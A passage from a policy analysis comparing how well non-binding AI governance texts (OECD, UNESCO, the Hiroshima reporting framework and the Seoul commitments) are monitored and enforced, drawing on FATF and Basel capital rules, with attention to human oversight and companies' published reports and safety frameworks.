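A loosening of AI oversight would look much like this. The government had endorsed the standard, an outside body had assessed it, and legislators had cited the standard when they passed the law. None of that prevented the exemption four years later. A bank in the Philippines cannot easily do without access to dollars, but few foreign banks could afford to cut off New York.

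### Why Basel gave way

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually want to hold less of it because it is an expensive way to fund loans, so a government that enforces a strict standard may worry that its banks will lose business to foreign ones. Governments have a similar worry about AI. Basel is therefore in one respect a better comparison than FATF, because its main participants are rivals of roughly equal weight and each can hurt its own industry by complying alone.

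The Basel Committee's members check one another's rules and publish a grade, but they do not put members with bad grades on a grey list. In 2014 the committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that EU banks did not have to hold capital against certain risks in derivatives trades with ordinary companies. The EU kept this exemption when it revised its rules ten years later.

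The committee completed its latest package in 2017. Among other things, the package limits how far banks can reduce their capital by using their own models to estimate risk. Members were supposed to start applying it in January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU, the UK and the United States all missed the later date.

The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027. The European Commission said it wanted to protect European banks from unfair competition while other countries, above all the United States, had yet to act. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, moved its start date from 2026 to January 2027. Its reasons included uncertainty about when the United States would act, as well as competitiveness and growth.

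American regulators proposed their version of the Basel rules in July 2023 and estimated that it would raise capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned against it, arguing that it went beyond both the Basel text and the European rules. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered to reduce the increase to about 9 percent for the largest banks, but regulators never adopted that version either. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies rescinded the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's Reuters report *Bowman* (2026).

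The Basel standard was meant to let governments raise capital requirements together so that none would lose out. Once the United States hesitated, the EU and the UK could cite its delay to justify their own, and American banks could point to softer rules in Europe. These comparisons made lower requirements look like a way to treat domestic banks fairly.

The standard may still have had some effect. All three governments describe their rules as versions of Basel, and none has openly abandoned it. But their supervisors remember the 2008 financial crisis and might have wanted higher capital requirements even without an international standard.

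### Did governments only promise what they already did?

Suppose ten countries each agree to limit a pollutant to 100 tonnes a year, and none of them emits more than 90. All ten will comply, but the agreement will not have reduced emissions. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that much of the apparent success of international agreements is of this kind, because states often sign texts that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a text changed anyone's behaviour.

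"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. It argues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because each state has more to gain by cheating. If this is right, the success of a shallow agreement without penalties doesn't show that a deep one would also work without them.

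Their main target was the "managerial" school associated with Abram and Antonia Chayes's *On compliance* (1993). The Chayeses think that states generally intend to keep their agreements. When states fall short, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to comply, or change takes time. Threats would not solve any of these problems, but clearer rules, technical help and regular discussion might. Downs, one of these critics, later summarised the school's position in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* as holding that formal enforcement is almost irrelevant.

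Chayes and Chayes also respond to the charge that they misread the evidence. They argue that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with international agreements, so the claim that states generally comply and the claim that they break agreements whenever it suits them are both starting assumptions rather than findings. On this reasoning, a simple count of shallow agreements cannot refute the managerial view, but a count of kept promises cannot support it either.

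FATF and Basel allow a more direct test, because both asked for real changes. The listed countries had no strong laws on terrorist financing in 2009, so FATF was not just recording what they already did. Most of them had no part in writing the Recommendations, which a small group of mainly rich countries drew up. The managerial school can attribute some of their early failures to a lack of capacity, and inspectors gave them specific advice. But many of them changed their laws only under threat of a penalty, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

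The Basel delays are harder for the managerial school to explain. The United States, the EU and the UK have some of the best-staffed bank regulators in the world. They helped write the standard, which sets out its requirements over hundreds of pages, and they had more than four years to prepare for the original deadline. These governments seem to have delayed deliberately because they found compliance too costly.

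### A checklist for other non-binding texts

Two cases from finance can't show how much each feature matters by itself. They do suggest what to look for in a text that is supposed to restrain governments:

1. *Precision.* An outsider can tell when a government has gone below the standard, as an inspector can when a criminal code lacks an offence.
2. *Independent assessment.* Somebody other than the government examines its rules and can publish the result over its objections.
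3. *Named results.* The assessor singles out individual governments on a regular schedule, so that journalists, investors and opposition parties know whom to blame.
4. *A cost at home.* A bad result hurts people with political influence, as grey-listing hurt banks, and they have a reason to lobby for compliance.
5. *Reach over powerful states.* The cost is large enough to matter to the governments most able to ignore it.
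6. *Depth.* The text asks for more than its signatories were already doing. Governments that write their own standard have an obvious temptation to set it low.
7. *Protection against reversal.* Assessors come back often enough to catch a repeal. FATF's full evaluations are roughly ten years apart, which leaves plenty of time to undo a reform.
8. *Assurance about rivals.* Each government can see that its competitors are keeping to the same minimum, and a delay by one of them does not release the rest.

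## What do governments have to report, and who checks?

FATF sends inspectors to check whether a country lacks a required law. The OECD and UNESCO assess a country's AI policy in depth only if its government co-operates, and otherwise rely largely on what officials send them. Companies report separately under the Hiroshima Code.

### A committee reports to the OECD, not each government

No Adherent has to tell the OECD how it applies the AI Principles. Instead, the OECD Recommendation instructs the Digital Policy Committee to report to the OECD Council on whether Adherents are implementing the text, how widely it has spread and whether it is still relevant. Both the committee and the Council consist of representatives of member governments, so governments write and receive the report on their own implementation.

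The first report came in 2024, five years after the Council adopted the text. The next is due by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and later ones are due at least every ten years. If a government repealed an oversight rule in June 2029, just after that report, the committee might not have to report again until 2039.

In 2024 the committee concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it "remains fully relevant". The OECD's summary, printed with the Recommendation, doesn't identify any government that did well or badly, and gives no evidence that Adherents were implementing it. It's also unclear what would have counted as failure, since governments are only expected to do their best under the Recommendation.

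The shortcomings listed in the summary are all in the Recommendation's text. The committee found that some provisions needed clarifying and others had to take account of generative AI, so the Council amended the Recommendation. The OECD's only full review so far therefore ended with governments changing the standard, including the wording on human determination, which they arguably weakened.

### Would a repeal show up in the OECD's data?

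The OECD also runs a public database of AI policies, the Policy Navigator, which it describes as "a living repository from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations" (OECD, 2026). National contact points can add entries, and OECD analysts can update them. In May 2026, for example, a contact point added an entry on UNESCO's AI Recommendation, and an analyst updated it six days later. So someone outside the government looks at the entries, but editing a description doesn't involve checking whether officials follow the policy.

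A database of this kind is probably better at recording new policies than repealed ones. Officials want people to know about a new AI strategy, but they have little reason to update the database when their minister abolishes a right to human review. An OECD analyst could update the entry for them, but would first have to notice the repeal.

The OECD.AI Index is more ambitious. It combines 28 indicators to assess how countries implement the Recommendation (OECD, 2026, foreword). It covers the 38 OECD members but not yet the other nine Adherents. The OECD published the methodology in February 2026, and an interactive version of the Index was online by early December.

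An earlier description of the project by the OECD set out to cover all aspects of the Principles, and to help governments assess the trustworthiness of AI policies as well as their innovativeness. The Index that the OECD eventually produced has five components, which match its five recommendations on national policy:

- investment in research;
- the wider AI ecosystem, including data and computing;
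- the governance and policy environment;
- skills and the labour market;
- international co-operation.

None of those recommendations mentions human oversight, so it is not a component. The closest component is governance, where a law requiring human review might count as one policy among many.

A country's score could fall after it loosened its rules, but the fall would be hard to see. If all 28 indicators had equal weight, which is a simplification, a repeal that took a single indicator from full marks to zero would lower the country's score by less than four points out of 100. Higher spending on research could make up for that. The OECD also fills gaps in the data with estimates, and it warns that the indicators may change from one year to the next, so readers should interpret changes in the Index "with care".

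The OECD adds that the Index is not a ranking, does not measure implementation in absolute terms and does not prescribe policies. These cautions are reasonable for a new statistical product, but a minister can easily use them to answer anyone who cites a lower score. Unlike the US report on human trafficking, the Index does not put pressure on governments by grading them.

### UNESCO's duty to report on a voluntary text

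Article VIII of UNESCO's Constitution requires members to report what they have done about its recommendations, at times the General Conference sets. This duty comes with membership, so it applies even where a recommendation's provisions are voluntary. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026 and will then have no such duty.

When states adopted the AI Recommendation in 2021, Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, said the agency would ask them "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

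Paragraphs 131 to 134 of the Recommendation also cover monitoring, but are separate from this duty. In them, UNESCO advises states to evaluate their own policies on AI ethics, involve the people affected and consider setting up bodies such as an ethics commission, and it offers methods and training to help. The paragraphs set no timetable and assign no outside body to check the results. A state could ignore all four paragraphs and still meet its constitutional duty by filling in UNESCO's questionnaire.

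Germany submitted its first answers on AI in February 2025. There were 44 questions, on subjects as varied as the digital gender gap and the number of data centres per person. Three of them come close to oversight:

1. Does the country have binding laws that mention AI?
2. Must the government tell people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services?
3. Is there a law or policy on monitoring and redress for harm that AI causes?

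Germany answered yes to all three, relying heavily on the EU's AI Act. None of the 44 questions asks whether a human must review or be able to override an AI system's decisions, or whether the government has repealed or weakened a rule since 2021. A state that deleted a right to human review from its AI law but kept the rest could truthfully give the same answers as before.

Answers also go out of date quickly. Germany wrote that negotiations on an EU AI liability directive were continuing. The same month, the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal. On UNESCO's usual four-year cycle, Germany would not have to update its answer until 2029.

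It is unclear how many other states have reported on the AI Recommendation. Reporting is better documented for the Recommendation on Open Science, which the General Conference adopted at the same session in 2021. By June 2025, 77 countries, or about 40 percent of the membership, had reported on it, according to UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025). If the rate were the same for AI, well over 100 governments would not have reported.

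Some of the 77 described better co-ordination and new national platforms. Others admitted problems such as low awareness and fragmented systems. A government can report problems like these without much embarrassment, because they suggest that it needs more time or help. Reporting that parliament had deliberately reversed a reform would be harder.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in December 2022, examines individual countries more closely. Member states had asked for a tool to help them identify "their status at specific moments of their readiness trajectory". It is a voluntary form of policy support.

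India is the clearest example of a major AI power that has completed an assessment. UNESCO worked on it with a law firm and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's own AI programme, consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. The assessment covered governance, infrastructure and workforce readiness, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Consultation on that scale can uncover problems that a questionnaire would miss. But the ministry in charge of AI launched the report jointly with UNESCO, so the report is unlikely to contain blunt criticism of that ministry.

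Smaller countries have also taken part. UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* came out in November 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reported that the country's national AI agency worked with UNESCO on an assessment, which credited El Salvador's legal framework for its higher position in regional AI readiness rankings.

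Germany told UNESCO that it had not used the methodology and was not interested in doing so. It had commissioned its own academic study in 2021. Nothing obliges the United States or China to take part either. Because the assessment describes a country at one moment, it would reveal a later weakening of oversight only if the government agreed to a second assessment.

Taking part in an assessment is easily confused with complying with the UNESCO Recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a regular review of national AI policies by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists many countries as "signaling progress" on the Recommendation because they have used the assessment methodology. A government can get that description by agreeing to an assessment, whatever the assessors find.

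### What UNESCO's evaluators found in culture

UNESCO has used the same constitutional procedure for much longer in culture. To examine how well it works, internal evaluators Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders (2024) interviewed staff and outside analysts and surveyed officials from 110 countries for *Evaluation of UNESCO’s Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector’s Conventions and Recommendations*. They compared recommendations with conventions, which bind the states that join them.

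| Subject of the text | Type | States reporting, previous cycle | States reporting, latest cycle | Spending on analysis of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World heritage | Convention | 93% | 99% | $258,401 |
| Intangible heritage | Convention | 28% | 94% | $230,765 |
| Illicit trade in cultural property | Convention | 50% | 64% | $6,000 |
| Diversity of cultural expressions | Convention | 30% | 62% | $118,956 |
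| Cultural property in armed conflict | Convention | 27% | 44% | $6,000 |
| Historic urban landscapes | Recommendation | 28% | 36% | $12,500 |
| Status of the artist | Recommendation | 26% | 35% | $25,560 |
| Museums | Recommendation | 29% | 21% | $8,576 |

In the latest cycle, every convention had a higher reporting rate than any recommendation, though the rates for the two heritage conventions count only regions that have already reported. Legal force may be part of the reason, but it cannot explain why reporting on intangible heritage rose from 28 to 94 percent under the same convention. UNESCO had meanwhile introduced a regional training programme. This suggests that UNESCO could raise the reporting rate on AI by spending more on reporting, even if the AI text remained voluntary.

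More reports would not necessarily be more reliable. The experts who analysed the culture reports told the evaluators that states often gave no sources for their answers, and UNESCO's staff have no mandate to verify those answers. Many officials would apparently accept some checking. Half of those surveyed favoured review by expert bodies, and only 16 percent saw no need for verification. But the people who fill in questionnaires may not be the ones who decide whether to give UNESCO the power to check reports.

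Some experts also noticed that states answered the same question differently from one cycle to the next, and the form had no space to explain why. If a government answered "yes" to a question about human review in 2025 and "no" in 2029, an analyst would not know whether it had loosened oversight by repealing a law or a new official had understood the question differently. UNESCO told some of the experts to report the answers as they stood, without interpreting them.

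Outsiders would find it even harder to spot the change. UNESCO publishes consolidated reports on its three culture recommendations but not the individual country reports behind them. So an opposition politician can't compare what the government told UNESCO with what it did unless the country publishes its answers, as Germany did on AI.

Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders also found that governing bodies spent little time discussing the reports when they met. UNESCO staff and member states both asked for some form of follow-up. The culture staff have to submit documents on the three recommendations to a committee of UNESCO's Executive Board every six months, although states provide new information only every four years.

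The evaluators compared this with the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine one another's human rights records at the UN. UNESCO's AI questionnaire goes only to the government, whereas states conducting a Universal Periodic Review have information from UN bodies and third parties as well as the government's own report. A disability rights group could use that procedure to point out that its government had abolished human review of benefit decisions.

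### If a government repealed a rule in January 2027

Suppose that in January 2027 parliament abolishes the caseworkers' checks at the welfare agency from the earlier example. Within a year, the change might appear in the OECD's policy database if a contact point or an analyst updated the entry. The yearly update of the Index might also reflect it, but probably too slightly for anyone to notice. The OECD committee's next report to the Council could be more than two years away. If the country had reported to UNESCO in 2025, UNESCO would ask for answers again in about 2029, and the current questions would not require the government to mention the repeal.

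When a parliament repeals a law, the vote is public and journalists can report it the same day. The OECD or UNESCO could add an authoritative judgement that the repeal takes the country below the standard its government endorsed. FATF makes such judgements about laws that anyone can look up, but neither the OECD's nor UNESCO's AI text has an equivalent process.

Advocacy groups can work faster. The Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for human oversight throughout an AI system's life, including an obligation to terminate systems. It could criticise the repeal in its next review. But the government never agreed to answer to the Center and could dismiss the criticism as one group's opinion.

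Even if an OECD committee or UNESCO's Executive Board took up the case, the texts attach no consequences to a bad finding. Under the OECD Recommendation, the Digital Policy Committee writes guidance, hosts discussions and reports on the text as a whole. The Recommendation does not provide for ruling on an individual Adherent or suspending one. UNESCO's governing bodies can discuss a consolidated report, but no loan or investment depends on the result.

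Delegates from other countries could still ask the government at a meeting to explain itself. Chayes and Chayes would expect this to help a state that had weakened oversight by accident, perhaps because nobody in the welfare ministry knew about UNESCO's paragraph 38. A government that had deliberately abolished the checks, to save money or keep up with a rival, would already have an explanation to give.

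## What have the Hiroshima reports revealed?

The OECD publishes every report it receives from companies and other organisations under the Hiroshima reporting framework, in full and under the organisation's name. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anyone can read how OpenAI or Microsoft describes its controls over AI, but checking whether the description is accurate is much harder.

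### How the framework works

In March 2024 the G7 countries decided to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code, and asked the OECD for help. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries. Companies helped to shape the questions they would later answer. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 members of the task force that informed the work, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

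The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework opened in February 2025. Any organisation that developed or deployed advanced AI could take part if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had endorsed the OECD Principles. Chinese developers could not report because China met none of these conditions. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the same rule excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. "Advanced AI" was a loose term, however, and a preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice.

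The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered the 11 actions of the Hiroshima Code. Most were open questions, such as how the organisation protects privacy or tests a model before release, and answers had no page limit. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had no questions about AI agents or about human oversight, which the code does not mention either.

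Organisations can report at any time, and the OECD encourages them to update their reports every year. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports. On the first form, organisations only had to tick a box confirming that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD also offers participants recognition under a HAIP brand, but says this does not certify that they follow the code.

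### What the first 25 reports contained

The OECD published 19 reports in the spring of 2025 and another six by the end of the year. Its analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations, and its *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about individual models, whereas those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders rarely see. Several participants said that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

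Bogen and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, looked at 24 of the reports, conducted interviews, and surveyed 110 people who work on or study AI. They found the reports hard to compare. Lengths ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models.

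The larger problem was that most answers were too general to check. Organisations described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also didn't clearly distinguish safeguards they already had from those they were planning or piloting. If a company writes that staff review high-risk uses, for example, a reader may not be able to tell whether staff already do this or the company only plans for them to.

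Bogen and colleagues attribute some of this to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer without explaining how it does X or how well it works. But they found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and directed readers to their own published documents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out, so the group had no obvious motive to exaggerate the reports' weaknesses.

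### The same question, two answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on 15 April 2025, OpenAI in 30 pages and Anthropic in 10. The first questionnaire had no question on human oversight, but it asked how each organisation classifies the risks of AI, which gave companies a chance to mention oversight.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists eight kinds of risk in its answer, including "inadequate human-in-the-loop processes or unclear escalation paths". A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an otherwise automatic process, for instance by approving each step. OpenAI says it uses scorecards to assess these risks at various stages of development and deployment. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which refers readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's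 website.

OpenAI's answer shows that the company regards weak human oversight as a risk and has a procedure for scoring it. The answer does not reveal what score any product received, which decisions need a person's approval, or who can overrule a product team that wants to go ahead. Anthropic's answer only refers readers to its website. The website might contain more than OpenAI's report does, so the short answer is not evidence of weak oversight. But a company can edit its website at any time, and a reader in two years may be unable to reconstruct what it contained in April 2025.

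The OECD also asked what steps each organisation takes to address risks throughout a system's life. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs and mentioned that it monitors advanced AI agents in real time through pipelines that "track and enforce safe behavior". It did not explain whether a person or software watches those pipelines. Anthropic again referred readers to its website. Asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, both companies answered "yes", which was all the form required.

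These are two of the most closely watched AI developers in the world, but a customer choosing between them could not tell from their answers which one gives people more control over its systems.

### Version 2.0 and who has used it

In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. Organisations now state whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers or a combination, and each question lists the roles it applies to. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool can therefore skip the questions about training data. Many questions now have tick boxes, often with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice.

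More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. Many were small French companies. The list also included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Anthropic.

By the end of November, about 20 of them had reported, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic reported without having pledged, and Google appears to have reported again. Amazon and Mistral AI had not reported. Amazon's yearly update was only a month late, since its previous report dated from 31 October 2025. Mistral AI had never reported, although it belonged to the task force. Meta, another member, has not reported in either year.

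| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |

At least nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not reported again. They still have time to contribute to the OECD's next full analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

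Participation seems to depend partly on which government promotes the framework. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025. French organisations submitted none that year, but ten reported after France hosted the launch of version 2.0 during its G7 presidency. No organisation based in Britain or Italy reported in either year, though both countries belong to the G7.

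### Can anyone stop the agents?

An AI agent might read a customer's complaint, decide it is justified and pay a refund before any employee sees the complaint. Human oversight could mean approving the refund in advance, stepping in while the agent is working, or shutting the agent down.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is the first version to ask about controls on AI agents. Organisations that develop or deploy agents have to indicate which controls they apply. One option is "human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms", for which the OECD's examples are approval requirements for sensitive actions, escalation paths and interfaces for interrupting the agent. Other options are limits on what an agent can do, monitoring, and logs of its actions. An organisation can also report that it has no controls yet. A separate question about monitoring after release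 includes an option for emergency controls, such as the ability to interrupt a series of actions or withdraw an agent's authority.

This is a real improvement, but a tick is weak evidence because approval, escalation and interruption share one box, even though they give people very different amounts of control. A retailer whose staff approve every refund would tick it, and so would one whose agent pays refunds on its own and refers only the most unusual cases to a supervisor. The OECD does not ask how often staff reject an agent's proposals, how long it takes to stop an agent, or whether anyone has tried to stop one. Organisations can include these details elsewhere on the form, when they explain their approach to risk management, but they don't have to.

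The first analyses of version 2.0 use 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, introduces the sample, and *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, examines the agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, for uses including customer service, legal research and healthcare. Some have only a handful of internal research agents, while at least one has included agent features in thousands of product releases.

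| Practice reported | Organisations, out of 26 with agents |
|---|---|
| Specific ways to identify risks from agents | 20 |
| An account of how agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessment of the whole system as well as the model | 8 |

The last row matters most for human control. Assessing the whole system means looking at the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. The same model is fairly harmless when it drafts replies to customers but much riskier when it can also move money, so a company that assesses only the model may not know which actions need a person's approval. One very small firm reported that it checks what each AI tool "could do without human action", which shows that such an assessment does not require a large safety department.

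The other 18 organisations may carry out similar assessments without describing them. The sample is also small, and because it consists entirely of volunteers, the figures are probably better than they would be for the industry as a whole. Even among these volunteers, six of the 26 reported no specific way of identifying risks from their agents.

### Overlap with the EU's AI Act

Large developers that sell in Europe also have to document their models under the EU's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A company that has prepared this material has already answered many of the OECD's questions about testing, security and incidents.

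The OECD has tried to make use of the overlap between reporting frameworks. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes a plan to compare existing frameworks after the 2024 pilot and avoid duplication where possible. Version 2.0 lists the EU's code of practice among the frameworks that an organisation can say it uses. Its question about thresholds for severe risks refers to the Seoul commitments, and two other questions reflect promises that companies made in New Delhi. In posts listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, Paula Goldman of Salesforce explains how the company thinks the framework can make AI governance less fragmented, and Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter discuss how version 2.0 and the EU's instruments complement each other.

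The OECD states that taking part in the Hiroshima reporting framework does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A company can reuse text from its Hiroshima report, but it still has to meet its EU obligations separately. Anyone can read the Hiroshima reports, but nobody checks them. The EU's AI Office can question what a company tells it and fine the company for misleading answers, though the public sees little of that exchange.

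European law has also influenced companies' Hiroshima reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the first reports emphasised EU legislation as a source for companies' approach to AI governance. Some practices that companies describe under the voluntary code may therefore exist because a binding law requires them, and readers cannot easily tell which would continue without it.

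### Is an unchecked report worth having?

Companies can learn from one another's reports. A small developer with no process for handling incidents can read how a dozen others do it, and a business customer can see whether a supplier claims to use outside testers. The tick boxes in version 2.0 make this easier. Public reports also let employees and journalists hold a company to what it has said. If a company reports that it can interrupt its agents and one of them later runs for hours because nobody can stop it, the company will have to explain the discrepancy.

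These benefits depend on who chooses to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force took part in the first round, even though they knew the framework best. A developer with poor controls can opt out, and its absence isn't proof of poor controls, because a developer with good controls might also opt out to save staff time.

The lack of verification also makes it hard to draw conclusions from the reports. In announcing its analysis of the first round, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the analysis relied on what 20 organisations had written about themselves. Bogen and colleagues suggest that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what they found. This would help readers decide how far to trust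 a report without requiring the OECD to inspect anyone.

The framework also does not single out poor performers, as FATF's lists do, or penalise organisations that report badly or not at all. Participants strongly object to any ranking of their reports, which they say would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their objection is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted it had no way to interrupt its agents would rank below one that falsely claimed to have one. The OECD would need to verify reports before it could rank them fairly, and companies that disliked verification or ranking could stop reporting.

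Governments could encourage reporting without ranking anyone. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favor when awarding contracts or funding. A company that wanted to sell software to a ministry would then be at a disadvantage if it didn't report. But the pressure would last only as long as the ministry chose to apply it, so it is poor protection against a government that has lost interest in oversight.

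The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but does not think voluntary reporting is enough. In a 2025 statement to G7 leaders, partly reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP called for "enforceable policies" that would turn the Hiroshima principles into law. It also wanted standards for human oversight of every AI system that affects people's rights. The current questionnaire would not show whether companies met such standards, because its questions about human control are mostly about agents and the testing of risky systems.

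### Why governments are missing from the reports

The OECD's reporting form covers organisations' own practices. Governments appear on it mainly as regulators that receive information or as partners in research and testing. For example, organisations can indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part in their red-teaming. They do not have to say which of their safeguards the law requires, or whether the law has changed since their last report.

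A company's answers could therefore stay the same after a government loosens its rules. Suppose a company ticks the box for "regulatory reporting as relevant" in 2026, and the government then abolishes the duty to report serious AI incidents to a regulator. The company could truthfully tick the same box in 2027, because "as relevant" covers the case where it no longer has to report anything.

The same applies to the welfare agency that abolished caseworkers' checks on housing benefit refusals. The company that supplied the software might report that it had built in a step for a caseworker to approve each refusal. That statement would remain true after the agency switched the step off. The agency's decision would appear only if the agency submitted its own report. Even then, the agency could leave it out, because the OECD doesn't ask deployers whether people can have a human review an automated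 decision.

Public bodies can take part. RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, reported in 2026, but no ministry or regulator has. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* proposes expanding the Hiroshima Code to include guidelines for governments' own use of AI and ways for people to seek redress when AI harms them. If the G7 agreed, the OECD would have a reason to ask public bodies about both.

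The OECD also does not ask companies about their attempts to influence the rules. Google and OpenAI both submitted Hiroshima reports in April 2025, but a reader who wants to know what either company was asking governments to do about oversight has to look elsewhere, for example at the submissions on state AI laws that Abiri collected.

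## Have the companies kept the Seoul commitments?

Companies that follow the Hiroshima Code send their reports to the OECD, which publishes them in one place, but the Seoul commitments have no equivalent system. Each company that signed them promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. If it later changes its approach, it should explain why in "public updates". The commitments name no body to receive the frameworks, grade them or keep a register of changes, and researchers and campaigners have taken on much of that work.

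Most signatories have published a safety framework, but at least six have not. Several leading developers have also weakened the hardest promise, not to develop or deploy a model they could not make safe enough.

### Who met the deadline?

Three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the policy's third version. Their promise to publish was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they had already done it. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not, and all three published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, which suggests that the deadline influenced them.

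xAI had only a draft in time for the summit and released its final version in August 2025.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced its grades for the 16 original signatories. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group assessed what each framework contained as well as whether it existed. It considered the risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

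A later count covers the companies that joined after the summit as well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, identified 12 companies with published frameworks and six that had promised one and not delivered:

- Mistral AI;
- Inflection AI, an American developer;
- the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates;
- the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax.

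That leaves two of the 20 signatories, IBM and Samsung Electronics, which appear in neither group.

Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still had no framework 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index, which used evidence up to June 2026, ranked Mistral AI last of nine companies. Mistral AI objected that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the Seoul commitments, which Mistral AI signed, make no exception for open models.

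### How good are the frameworks?

A company can publish a safety framework on time and still promise very little in it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, compares the 12 published frameworks but does not grade them. The frameworks describe how companies will test models for severe risks and respond to them, for example by protecting a model against theft or restricting how people can use it.

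Stelling and colleagues, who carried out their study at the nonprofit SaferAI, did grade the frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas:

1. identifying risks;
2. deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it;
3. reducing risks;
4. governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

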